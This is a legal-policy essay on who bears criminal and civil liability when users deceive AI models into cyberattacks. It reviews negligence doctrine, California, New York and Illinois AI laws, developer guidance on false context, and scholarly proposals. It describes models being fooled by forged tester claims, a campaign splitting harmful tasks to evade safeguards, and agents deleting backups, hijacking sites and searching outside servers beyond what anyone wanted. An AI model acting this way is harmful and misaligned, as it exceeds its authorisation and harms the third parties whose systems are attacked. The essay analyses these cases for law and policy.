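The philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued more generally in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that it can be fair to punish a person for negligently failing to think about a danger, as long as he had the ability and a fair opportunity to take care. A developer with a large security team and a year's notice of a lie commonly used to deceive its model would usually meet that condition, but a volunteer who publishes a small model in her spare time might not.

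Critics reply that the criminal law should generally punish only people who know they are doing something wrong. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for making threats on Facebook because the jury had to decide only whether a reasonable person would see his posts as threats. The Court said this standard conflicted with the usual requirement of awareness. But it was interpreting a statute that did not specify a state of mind, so the decision does not stop Congress from expressly making negligence enough for a conviction.

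Congress has made negligent water pollution a crime. In 1994 a worker on an Alaskan railway project hit an oil pipeline with a digger, and oil ran into a river. The supervisor, Edward Hanousek, was at home at the time. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction for negligently causing the spill, for which he received six months in prison. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. Justice Thomas dissented, concerned that the statute exposed people doing routine construction work to criminal penalties for ordinary carelessness.

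The case supports both sides. It shows that American courts will enforce a crime of negligence against a manager who was not present, and the prospect of prison probably makes other supervisors more careful around pipelines. But a construction supervisor can find out where the pipeline is and cover it, while a developer has to anticipate an unlimited number of false stories from people trying to defeat its precautions. There is also less agreement about what a careful developer would do.

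A sensible compromise would be to require recklessness for a conviction and leave ordinary negligence to civil courts. A developer would still be guilty if it knew its model accepted unsupported claims about security contracts, could have fixed the problem cheaply and chose not to. Gross negligence might be enough if somebody died, as it already is in manslaughter cases.

Other proposals rely on civil law. Paul Ohm, the law professor who testified at the September hearing, proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute, according to LaCasse. He would reserve strict liability for serious physical injury or death linked to an AI cyberattack. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The freight company would be such a third party, because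 it bought nothing from the developer.

Hawley also co-sponsored the AI LEAD Act in 2025. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would treat AI systems as products and allow civil claims for defective design and failure to warn. Its requirement of reasonable care resembles the new bill's requirement of reasonable safeguards, but failing to meet it would not be a crime. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) nevertheless argued that the AI LEAD Act and a second Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy.

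### What state laws already require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and puts its heaviest duties on developers that make the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Breaching these administrative duties can bring civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it is not a crime under SB 53.

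New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require large developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. California has since enacted two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

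Most crimes that users commit by deceiving AI models would fall below the reporting thresholds. *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America, explains that the laws in all three states require reports only of "critical safety incidents". These include incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which deception materially increases a catastrophic risk. The summary adds that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May. The theft of a freight company's customer records would be much smaller than the incidents these laws are meant to cover.

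Another limit in SB 53 is that its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by a model only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A director who reads and approves each stage of an attack is supervising the model, even though she does it to make the crime succeed. On this wording, her attack might not count even if it caused more than $1 billion in damage. If she approved every step without reading it, the state could argue that her supervision was not meaningful.

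The laws could still indirectly address users who deceive AI models. If a developer promises in its published framework to verify people who claim to be security testers and then fails to do so, California can seek a penalty. But a developer that makes no such promise avoids that risk, which gives it a reason to write a vague framework. Independent audits may help, because an auditor can point out known weaknesses that the framework omits.

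California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil lawsuits who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the freight company sued the director, she could not avoid paying by arguing that the model deleted the backups on its own. The law does not create a new duty, and the freight company would still have to prove the other parts of its claim.

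AB 316 also leaves other defences in place, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer could still argue that the director's lie caused the loss, because that argument blames a person rather than the model's autonomy. AB 316 does not apply to criminal prosecutions, where a defendant can still argue that he did not intend what the model did.

At the federal level, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House in September 2026. Roll Call reported that President Trump called them "morally binding". The commitments create no criminal offence, and a victim could not sue a company merely for breaking them.

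### What developers say about false context

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, notes that Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would cause harm. Claude can help with others even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could result.

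For example, many people ask how to scan a network for open connections, and the answer is in standard textbooks. An instruction to copy a named company's customer database is different, because the few senders who are lying could do serious harm. Thinking about the whole group of possible senders can also help when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, as the operators of the espionage campaign did. This approach works less well if each piece goes to a separate instance of the model with no information about the rest.

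An earlier version of Anthropic's guidance, which became public in late 2025, stated more directly that when someone gives false context to obtain help, at least part of the responsibility for the harm shifts to that person. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits customers from using its products to break into computer systems and from deliberately bypassing the models' safeguards to obtain harmful output.

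The moral claim is hard to dispute. If a man uses a convincing forged lease to get a locksmith to open a door, most of the blame belongs to the man. But "at least part" leaves open how much blame the locksmith should bear, and that share changes if the man has already used the lease on six other locksmiths and the police have circulated a copy.

A company's view of responsibility does not settle its legal liability. A usage policy is an agreement between the developer and its customer. It can give the developer grounds to close the customer's account or sue her for breach, but the freight company never agreed to it, and it does not change what prosecutors must prove. The director's guilt does not reduce the developer's either, because criminal law does not divide a fixed amount of guilt between defendants.

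Civil courts often divide damages among several people at fault. Under a widely followed American rule, a third person's crime does not protect a defendant from liability if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its guests' keys on an open counter cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar who takes one. If the reason to check a tester's claim is that criminals pretend to be testers, a developer that skipped the check would struggle to use the director's lie as its defence.

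Published guidance about false context can also become evidence. It supports a claim that the developer's safeguards were reasonable, because it shows that the developer took the problem seriously. But it also shows that the developer knew people would lie, which makes it hard for the developer to claim it never considered the risk. Anthropic warned in 2026 that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

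### Three proposals from legal scholars

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to refuse illegal acts, at least where the stakes are high. The concern is "AI henchmen" that obey their users even when this is illegal. A human employee may refuse to commit a crime for his boss or report it to the police, and a government or company that replaced its staff with obedient agents would lose that protection. The article argues that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or treating them as full legal persons.

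The freight-company case shows a weakness in this proposal. Testing a company's defences with its permission is lawful, so a model that believed the director's story could break into the servers while following the law as it understood the facts. Designers could tell the model to demand evidence, but she might forge it. Law-following agents would still make her easier to convict, because she would have to lie to get their help, and prosecutors could use the lie against her. None of this would help against a criminal who removed the refusal training from a freely downloadable model.

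In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that many legal rules depend on intentions, which they assume AI systems lack. They argue that the law should instead use objective standards, such as whether an agent's conduct was reasonable, and place responsibility on the people and companies that design and use the agents. Their main concern is that nobody should be held to a lower duty of care because they replaced a human worker with an AI agent.

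This would clarify the bill's phrase "reasonable safeguards". A competent human tester gets written permission listing the systems he may enter before he attacks a company's servers, rather than taking a stranger's word that it is fine. A model that starts without similar permission falls below the standard expected of the person it replaces. If a forged contract would also have fooled a careful human tester, the developer would have a good defence.

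But objective standards are much harder to justify in criminal law than in the civil disputes over defamation and copyright that Ayres and Balkin discuss. A court that treats a company as though it intended whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen can convict the company of an intentional crime for being careless. Hallevy's rule on natural and probable consequences has the same problem. The proposal works better as a guide to what counts as negligence than as a replacement for intent.

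In their article "Operational Agency", Mukherjee and Chang keep the requirement of human fault and look for evidence of it in the system's behaviour and safeguards. They also propose that courts draw a map showing how each person and AI agent involved contributed to the harm.

For the second developer, such an investigation might show that the company had tested the model against false claims of permission, seen it fail and released it anyway. That would be useful evidence of recklessness. The map would also help a court separate what the director instructed from what the model did on its own, such as deleting the backups.

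A model's behaviour may not reflect anything a human wanted, because developers train models rather than write in each behaviour, and a model may learn habits that they neither chose nor noticed. OpenAI's models persistently searched outside servers for answers, although nobody at the company seems to have wanted them to. A jury that saw the models' logs might mistake this persistence for a plan by the staff. Test reports, internal warnings and records of who read them would be better evidence of what the staff knew, and a court would need them before drawing any conclusion from the models' conduct.
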